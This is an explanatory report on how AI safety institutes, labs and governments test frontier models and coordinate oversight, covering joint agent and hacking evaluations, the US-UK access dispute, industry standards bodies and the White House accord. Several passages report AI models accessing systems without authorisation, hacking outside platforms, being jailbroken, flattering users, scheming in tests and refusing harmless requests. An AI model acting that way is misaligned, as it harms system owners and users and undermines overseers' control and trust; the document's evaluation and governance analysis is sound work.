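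An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction, or handled the risky task safely, asking the user a question if necessary. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, some scores had reached about 99%.

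These figures partly measure clumsiness, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work its tools in a vague or risky one. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The tools were simulations, and some didn't behave like the real products, which confused the agents. A few agents noticed that the situation was artificial. Each result also came from a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points meant only about three tasks.

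The AI judges caused more problems than before. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In others, an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both judges were stricter in Mandarin. An institute that relied on only one judge could have published a very different pass rate from the same transcripts.

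Some members tried variations. France rewrote the judge's instructions so that the judge no longer had to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and tried the new instructions on a model that France hosted itself. Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but one did worse on fraud tests than a smaller model from the same family, and the testers couldn't explain why.

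#### What changed the hacking results

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models, E and F, using 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle and then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. Model F solved more than half of Intercode within 125,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), while neither model solved much more than 5% of Cybench within 150,000. Neither adding instructions to reason carefully nor removing one of the agent's tools made a significant difference.

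Temperature mattered here only for Model E, which became less successful at high settings. Model F was probably unaffected because its other settings already limited how varied its output could be. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature without having tested their models under comparable conditions.

The testers also found that doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens hardly changed its success rate on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. It had been using up tokens on approaches that didn't work.

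Random variation between attempts was a bigger problem. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. Testing a model once on each puzzle would therefore give a noisy result, while counting a puzzle as solved after one success in ten attempts would make the same model look much more dangerous. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but the next five reduced it little.

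The models tested in these exercises are long out of date, and their scores are of little use for judging current ones. The findings about method should stay useful for longer. They are also a good argument for having a network, since an institute working alone might never have noticed how much its results depended on its own choices.

#### Who did the work

The members didn't share this work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues compiled each institute's role from the published reports. In all three exercises, Singapore and Britain led part of the work and ran models. The US led the pilot but had only a small part in the second exercise. It had no part in the third, though that exercise used a version of Cybench that the US centre had built.

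There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya did take on a larger role, marking and analysing Swahili answers in the second exercise and writing ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring rules. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, isn't a member of the network, so it had no control over the scoring.

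Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give an institute the ability to conduct one. They want every member to lead at least one part of an exercise and to have direct access to the models. Their evidence is limited because a published report may leave out a smaller member's work, and Kenya and Canada may have been happy to specialise. Canada is rich, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. But an institute that only works on another institute's results will struggle to tell when they are wrong.

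### What the institutes agreed on

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, and set it up accordingly.
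- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should give estimates of uncertainty and design tests that resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points could have come from the joint tests. None would require a lab to change or delay a model, and none sets a pass mark. Adan, Guest and Araujo had advised the network not to address how much risk is acceptable, since that depends more on values than on evidence. The network can therefore help two governments agree on what a model can do while they still disagree on whether it should be released.

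The members left five questions open. They hadn't settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money and time are short, or how much to publish when describing a test might help someone misuse a model. They also disagreed on how flexible report templates should be, and didn't yet know how best to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

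Three institutes then took one question each. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, which suited it after two exercises on Moonshot. It recommended realistic test environments and combining fixed rules, AI judges and human reviewers. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding details such as dangerous biological data and techniques for defeating safeguards. On priorities, France recommended first asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with a test that needs few resources and going deeper only if it finds something. The July announcement lists no paper on theories of harm or on report templates.

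This is a sensible way to run a group with no staff, because each paper needs only one willing author, and a member can lead on a subject without having the most money or the best access to models. But questions nobody volunteers for can stay open indefinitely.

The network's first best-practice document came out at the same time, during a meeting in Seoul. It is for independent evaluators as well as governments, and covers how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model to perform as well as the test requires, and run tests and keep records. It builds on American guidance, most notably NIST's AI 800-2. NIST had noted in February that the points of agreement reflected much of the US centre's own work. Although the US had given up the chair, it had lost little influence over what the network wrote. The members will work on agents next.

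### The dispute over access

The British institute had long had better access to new models than its legal powers would suggest. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release publicly, and the institute was the only government body outside the US that could test it. The institute published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. In another test that spring, its staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such findings with the companies, which then try to fix the problems.

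Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the model it declined to submit, on 1 September. The company said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to others, including international partners, as quickly as possible. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

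On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

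#### The American case and the British reply

The American argument was about security. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were safe before partners received them. The official added that the labs were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The argument has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in American networks too, and the US would want to fix those flaws before more people have the model. Australia's prime minister had also just disclosed, as Business Standard reports, that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website.

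The request concerned only the order of testing, and the US never argued that Britain should be shut out for good. But the order matters when labs release models quickly. If a company releases a model as soon as the Americans finish testing it, the British test happens after the public has access, too late to stop a dangerous release.

It is also unclear how firm the policy had been. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That fits the official's description only if US agencies saw Astra first. De Zoete also stressed that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic hadn't singled Britain out. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes him as adding that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let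 it test models that were big jumps in capability.

The British government stayed calm in public. It called Britain a world leader in AI security, promised to keep working closely with the US, and said the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". It also lobbied in private, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, credits the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with persuading the White House to reverse course.

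In October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't give a full list, and Google wasn't one of the two companies named in reports of the White House's request. He told reporters he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the newest models, but he had also learned from the episode that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to the Indian Express.

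#### Why the network couldn't help

The US broke none of the network's rules, because the network has no rules about access. Each institute makes its own arrangements with the labs. Adan, Guest and Araujo had recommended keeping this arrangement in 2024. They worried that secrets would leak if ten governments shared them, and thought companies would prefer to choose whom they dealt with. They also suspected that labs cooperated with the British and American governments largely because the labs had operations in those countries and those governments could pressure them, which is leverage the network lacks.

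They were probably right about the pressure, but in September the US government could apply far more. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary agreements with the British institute, and each had to consider how the White House would react if it honoured its agreement. Earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the companies had reason to take a polite request from the White House seriously.

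A federation's leading member usually leads because it has something the others need. In this network, Britain has the money and the testers, but the US has authority over most of the companies whose models the members want to test. Coordinating the network gave Britain little leverage, since it could withhold nothing the Americans would have missed much. The other eight members were worse off because they had no access to Mythos in April. The September dispute was therefore over a privilege that, among the members other than the US, only Britain had ever had.

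One could read the episode more optimistically, since the reversal came within weeks, which suggests that somebody in Washington valued a second set of testers. Labs also have a reason to want a common arrangement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that they won't want to give every government access in a different way or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. Mutual recognition, under which members accept each other's results, would spare them some of that. But Britain got its access back because a minister lobbied for it, and the White House could repeat its request when the next model comes out.

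### Calls for a stronger centre

Adan, Guest and Araujo made the most detailed proposal for the network itself, with three kinds of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote and lead working groups, those with newer programmes would take part without a vote, and companies, universities and others would join particular projects as observers. China, which isn't a member, could join without a vote, or some of its research institutions could become observers.

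A small secretariat would organise all this. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the US, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other members would take turns alongside them. A joint fund would pay for the secretariat and for members that couldn't afford to take part in projects. Contributions could be voluntary at first and might later depend on the size of a country's economy. Companies and charities could sponsor projects, provided the network was open about it.

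A secretariat would keep work going when a government lost interest, and a fund could buy Kenya the computing power to run its own tests. Neither would have made any difference in September, because the plan deliberately keeps the secretariat from becoming an independent power and leaves model access to individual governments. A permanent American seat might have made it harder for the secretariat to object. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI. This could give the network's methods more standing with countries outside it, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a model either.

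The proposals became much more ambitious that autumn. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 political leaders endorsed. As the Hindustan Times (2026) reports, they want labs to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passes certain levels of capability. The statement is not binding and doesn't define those levels.

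The leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, so at least half of the network's members want a much stronger body than the one they belong to. The US, Britain and France did not sign, nor did China.

Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower measure, an international body to oversee advanced AI (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). It would keep a register of serious incidents, eventually open to the public, and set standards for containing models with hacking skills. Labs would at first have to keep such models disconnected from outside networks. The scientists didn't think voluntary commitments like the White House accord were enough. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said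 the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

The register seems the easiest of these ideas to start with. Governments could report incidents without showing each other any models, and the harm from a badly contained test has already crossed borders. Mandatory testing is much harder, because someone must have the power to stop a release.

#### Britain's G20 plan

Britain has chosen a slower route through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that small working groups succeeded then because they agreed on principles that each country implemented itself, according to ABC Color's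 *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). A similar arrangement for AI would leave most of the power with the members and give the central body little to do.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims: to keep humans in control of AI, make developers disclose risks and incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and ensure that the public benefits. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The network's work on methods may help here, because its members have already spent two years finding out which details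 of a test matter.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament. That timetable is awkward because, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait a year to act. The institute had written to him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Until there is an agreement or a law, the institute will still depend on voluntary access.

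Britain also has to persuade the US. On 22 September, Donald Trump told the UN that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. But his officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns with China at the time, so the US seems to object more to supervision by an international body than to talking with other governments.

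Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting from 4 December, calls the British plan a "coalition of the willing" and describes how hard it is to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. A coalition could still have some influence without the US, since the EU can already set conditions for labs that sell in Europe and Australia intends to require independent evaluation by law. If enough large markets demanded testing before release, a lab would lose many customers by refusing. But Europe might then require a lab to hand over a model that Washington had told it to keep in the US. In September, when the British institute and the White House wanted different things, Anthropic appears to have gone along with the White House.

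## What kind of central body have the AI companies tried to build?

So far the AI companies have built central bodies that can advise but not overrule them. The oldest, the Frontier Model Forum, publishes guidance and helps its members warn each other about problems. In the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each proposed a body that could keep an unsafe model off the American market. By December the only new arrangement the labs had signed was the White House accord, under which each company runs its own controls and hires its own auditor.

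### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The Forum announced the following year that Amazon and Meta had joined. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. Trade associations may lobby, but the Forum says it doesn't.

Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum under an operating board of representatives from the member companies. In *Our purpose*, which dates from the launch, the founders also promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. Advisers can't outvote the companies, though, so the Forum's supervisors all work for firms it might need to criticise.

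In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share safety information. The agreement covers flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. This sharing is probably the most useful thing the Forum does, because a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards often works on another's. But as far as the Forum has disclosed, each company still decides what is worth sharing. The Forum can't make a member test a model, delay a release or publish anything, and it has announced no penalty for members that withhold information.

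All six members of the Forum are American. The main American company outside it is Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Zhipu and Canada's Cohere are also outside. An overly high technical standard doesn't seem to be the reason they are absent. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, a definition made broad so that more companies could contribute. A lab could be nearly a year behind the leaders and still meet it.

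### The June shutdown and Hassabis's standards body

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. TechCentral explains that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same, but it had to switch off both of its own models worldwide. It could restore them only two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

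Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum, whose agreement covers flaws of this kind. The dispute still reached the Commerce Department, which, unlike the Forum, had the power to act.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a stronger body. He wanted the US government to back it and the labs to fund it. Its board would have a majority of independent technical experts, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test the most advanced models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own.

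At first, labs would voluntarily hand over their models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, labs could deploy a frontier model in the US only if it passed them. That rule would cover foreign and open models too, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. If someone found a flaw after release, the lab would fix it through an agreed process instead of waiting for a government directive.

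"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum length for the review but no minimum, so a lab could submit its model the day before release and still technically comply. A serious protocol would need a minimum, and the labs would probably argue about its length for the same reasons that three labs with different values disagreed over a seven-week rule.

Hassabis told Axios that labs would want to take part because being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", a sign that a lab matters. This might attract a company on the edge of the frontier. Google and OpenAI are already known to matter, so prestige gives them much less reason to submit a model they would rather release immediately.

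The best argument for industry funding is that testing is expensive. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that the body would need a lot of money to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for computing power. But if a few labs funded it, each would have a lot of influence. If three labs contributed equally, for example, any one of them could cut the budget by a third by withdrawing.

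The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed the plan within a day, and xAI's Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Others were suspicious, including Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere. He later accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests those rules protect. Developing countries would have no seat on the board either, although its decisions would affect which models reached them.

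Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, was more concerned about the voluntary first stage. Without penalties, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He argued that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee on banking worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

Hassabis's second stage would answer much of this objection for companies that want American customers. It would do less about a Chinese lab that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then download and run the model. The US could forbid the lab from selling the model, but no authority could recall copies that people had already downloaded.

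### Amodei's federal agency

Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that someone should test models before release, but wanted the government to have the final say. In a June essay he proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the legal power to block unsafe models.

The request came in the same month that the government switched off the company's best models, and the export-control order shows what can happen without such a law. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient. A law creating an agency could set out the grounds for blocking a model, a time limit and a right of appeal, and a lab could cite these limits if an official exceeded them. The law would protect labs only if it also limited the older export-control powers. Hassabis's plan, too, would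 leave those powers untouched.

An agency with the final say can still depend on companies for information. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs, and it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would have even more trouble keeping up, because labs change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. It would need good testers as well as legal power, and the industry funding in Hassabis's proposal might make them easier to hire.

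The Trump administration showed little interest in either route to compulsory testing. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The labs' joint plan originally included federal oversight. According to Stan, it stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on their own, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

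In September, OpenAI publicly confirmed only that the three companies were working on a standards body. They don't appear to have announced a launch, a final list of members, a board or any sanctions, so the Authority is best treated as a plan. Claims that they founded it in early October rest on weak sources.

Going ahead without the government may get the Authority started sooner, but it removes the second stage of Hassabis's design. The three labs can promise to submit their own models, but they can't require Meta or DeepSeek to pass a test before selling in the US. If one of the three ignored a bad result, the others could use only whatever remedies it had agreed to in advance.

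| Design | Who would run it | Who would pay | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | A board of member companies | The members | Only the lab itself |
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | A board with an independent majority | Mostly the labs | Only the lab itself |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same board | Mostly the labs | The body, through a rule on access to the US market |
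| Amodei's agency | The federal government | Presumably the government | The agency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced; by default, the lab itself |

### How FINRA gets its force

The labs like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model because it is private, but most of its power comes from law. The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public to join a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only general one. A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and keep doing the same business.

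When Congress authorised such associations in 1938, brokers didn't have to join, but Congress gave them a strong commercial reason to do so by letting members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other. A firm outside FINRA's predecessor therefore had to trade with members on the same terms as an ordinary customer. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

FINRA's rules also need government approval. FINRA proposes most changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself and discipline FINRA for failing to enforce them. This gives outsiders some protection against the cartel that Gomez fears, because big brokers who wrote a rule to keep small ones out would have to defend it to the SEC.

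Finally, FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

These powers depend on each other. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines. A brokerage that wants to stay in business still has to pay, because it would otherwise lose the right to trade, but someone who has left the industry can often ignore the fine. A voluntary AI body would have the same trouble collecting fines from any lab prepared to leave, unless the labs had deposited money beforehand or signed a contract that a court would enforce.

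Compulsory membership makes compliance much easier to sustain. In the earlier example, lab B gained 4.5 by cheating and then lost 4.5 per period, which put its threshold for *δ* at 0.5. Suppose B instead lost access to the American market for cheating, and with it 45 per period. The threshold would fall to 4.5/(4.5 + 45), or about 0.09. Even if the body caught only one breach in ten, B would still comply at a *δ* of 0.5. Without the threat of exclusion, the body would have to catch far more breaches to get the same result.

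FINRA can also survive expelling a member, its heaviest penalty, because it has more than 3,000 member firms, while the Standards Authority would start with three.

As reported, the Authority has none of the three sources of force. No law would make labs join, no regulator would approve its rules, and its founders haven't said how it would punish anyone. Hassabis's compulsory stage would supply at least the first by making the test a condition of market access. The labs might copy the 1938 approach and give members a commercial advantage over outsiders, but that could easily conflict with antitrust law. Congress had dealt with that problem for brokers.

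Adding legal force would also mean accepting more government involvement. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought that letting a private body put a company out of business without government supervision was probably unconstitutional. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same challenge, so the labs may not be able to give one FINRA's powers without an agency like the SEC overseeing it.

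### The White House accord, clause by clause

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) The accord has one page of text and a page of signatures. Its basic principle, quoted in Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Nothing in the rest of the accord moves this responsibility to a central body.

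The accord then calls for four layers of "robust internal processes and controls" to ensure that the technology behaves as its developers intend and that they find and fix problems promptly. The table lists each layer with the dates from the White House's 3 December statement, as CNA (2026) reported them.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date accepted on 3 December | What the company still decides |
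|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January | What the minimum is |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form the team by 31 December | Its size, seniority and powers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | Whom to hire, what they may see and whether to publish the result |
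| Independent board committee | Oversee the reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January | What to do about a serious finding |

The first layer, which is the most specific, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Under it, models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear reference to the year's incidents. The other layers follow a pattern that banks and public companies already use, in which managers run the controls, other staff test them, an outsider tests them again and directors read the results.

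After the four layers, the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is their only joint commitment in the accord. The accord closes with the remark that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though Infosecurity Magazine reports that the signatories commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

The pact's wording is weaker than its title suggests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. "Will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings. Martin used to negotiate agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Martin writes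 that a government lawyer there would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can ever show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way.

The December statement is an improvement by this standard, because anyone with access to a company's contracts can check whether it hired an auditor by the end of the year. It is much harder to check whether controls are "robust". But the deadlines are in an awkward order, since the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that an auditor might test. None of the reported deadlines is for a finished audit, so a board committee reviewing compliance in January could have at most a plan from the auditor.

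The accord's signatories don't match the Forum's members. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Musk signed for xAI, which had stayed out of the Forum, and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed. Of the eight companies in either group, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both. Meta isn't a founder of the planned Authority. If all three bodies wrote standards, Amazon would be subject to one set, Meta to two and OpenAI to three.

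### Should each company run its own controls?

Part of the case for leaving control with the companies is that they know their own systems better than governments do. These systems differ, so a single list of safeguards would fit some labs badly. This is the decentralisation theorem's argument for local choice, and it is fairly strong for the details of how a lab monitors its models. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* argues that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete, while a duty to have effective controls and let someone test them should last longer.

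A voluntary accord was also quick. The last of its December deadlines comes only four months after the signing, while the executive order that would have put the labs' standards body under federal oversight was never issued. The accord may later help legislators by showing which parts of the four layers work.

Companies already have some reasons to behave well without new rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which Outlook India describes as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. That pressure is considerable. In a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Ordinary law also applies. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that falsely told customers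 or investors that it had passed an audit could also face legal trouble for deceiving them.

OpenAI's actions gave both sides evidence that same week. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the company announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so a lab can hold back a model without a regulator's order. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, would have been little help if managers ignored it. The fourth layer might have helped if the warning had reached independent directors and they had been willing to overrule the chief executive.

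The most serious objection is that the accord sets no qualifications or test of independence for auditors, prescribes no audit method and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A lab could hire a lenient firm, show it only the controls that work and announce that it had passed. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) calls the arrangement a "giant loophole". The objection is sound, although Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

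Companies normally choose and pay their financial auditors, and this doesn't make the audits worthless. But auditors of American public companies have to apply published standards, and since the Enron scandal a separate board under the SEC has registered and inspected audit firms. The accord adopts the financial audit model without such standards or such a board. Who should set standards for AI evaluators, and whether evaluators need licences, is a separate problem.

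Critics also object that the companies set the standards they are audited against. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, notes that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its own standard even if that standard was far too low. Better auditors wouldn't solve this. Publishing their reports wouldn't either, but it would let outsiders compare the six standards and embarrass the company with the weakest one.

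The accord also does little about spillovers. Martin is mostly right that nothing in it changes the companies' commercial incentives, because a lab that tests for longer than its rivals still bears the whole cost of the delay. The accord doesn't mention slowing down, which Amodei had called for two weeks earlier. Meetings to set common standards might eventually deal with this, but the December list gave no date for producing those standards.

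The case for local choice is therefore convincing for methods but much weaker for the minimum standard those methods must meet. Letting Google and OpenAI monitor their models in different ways does little harm to the other labs. But if a lab sets a low standard for keeping a model inside its test environment, the harm falls on the owners of outside systems. Alaska Native News relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

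The signatories and the White House don't agree on whether the accord is finished. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump has also suggested a ten-person board to oversee AI safety across the industry, but he hasn't named its members or said what it could do. It would be the first central body above the six companies. If it couldn't see their audits, it would have to rely on what they chose to tell it.

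## Why is it hard for rival labs to test each other and agree on limits?

The labs know more about testing frontier models than almost anyone else, but a lab that tests a rival's model may learn how to copy it, and it stands to gain if the results embarrass the rival. Agreeing on limits is even harder, because US antitrust law stops competitors from jointly holding back their products. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests in 2025 and discussed a contract for more in 2026, but only for models that customers could already use.

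### The exchange of 2025

In June and early July 2025, each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. Both tested through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other. They published their reports on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by having an agent built on Claude invent high-stakes situations and play the users in them. Another Claude model scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with bomb recipes or attack plans when their standing instructions encouraged it, and a simple direct request was usually enough.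 o3, which reasons before it answers, was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 and more cautious than Claude Opus 4. It also refused harmless requests more often than the others, though only in about 4% of these extreme scenarios. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. On hard factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made things up more often. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason first than when it couldn't.

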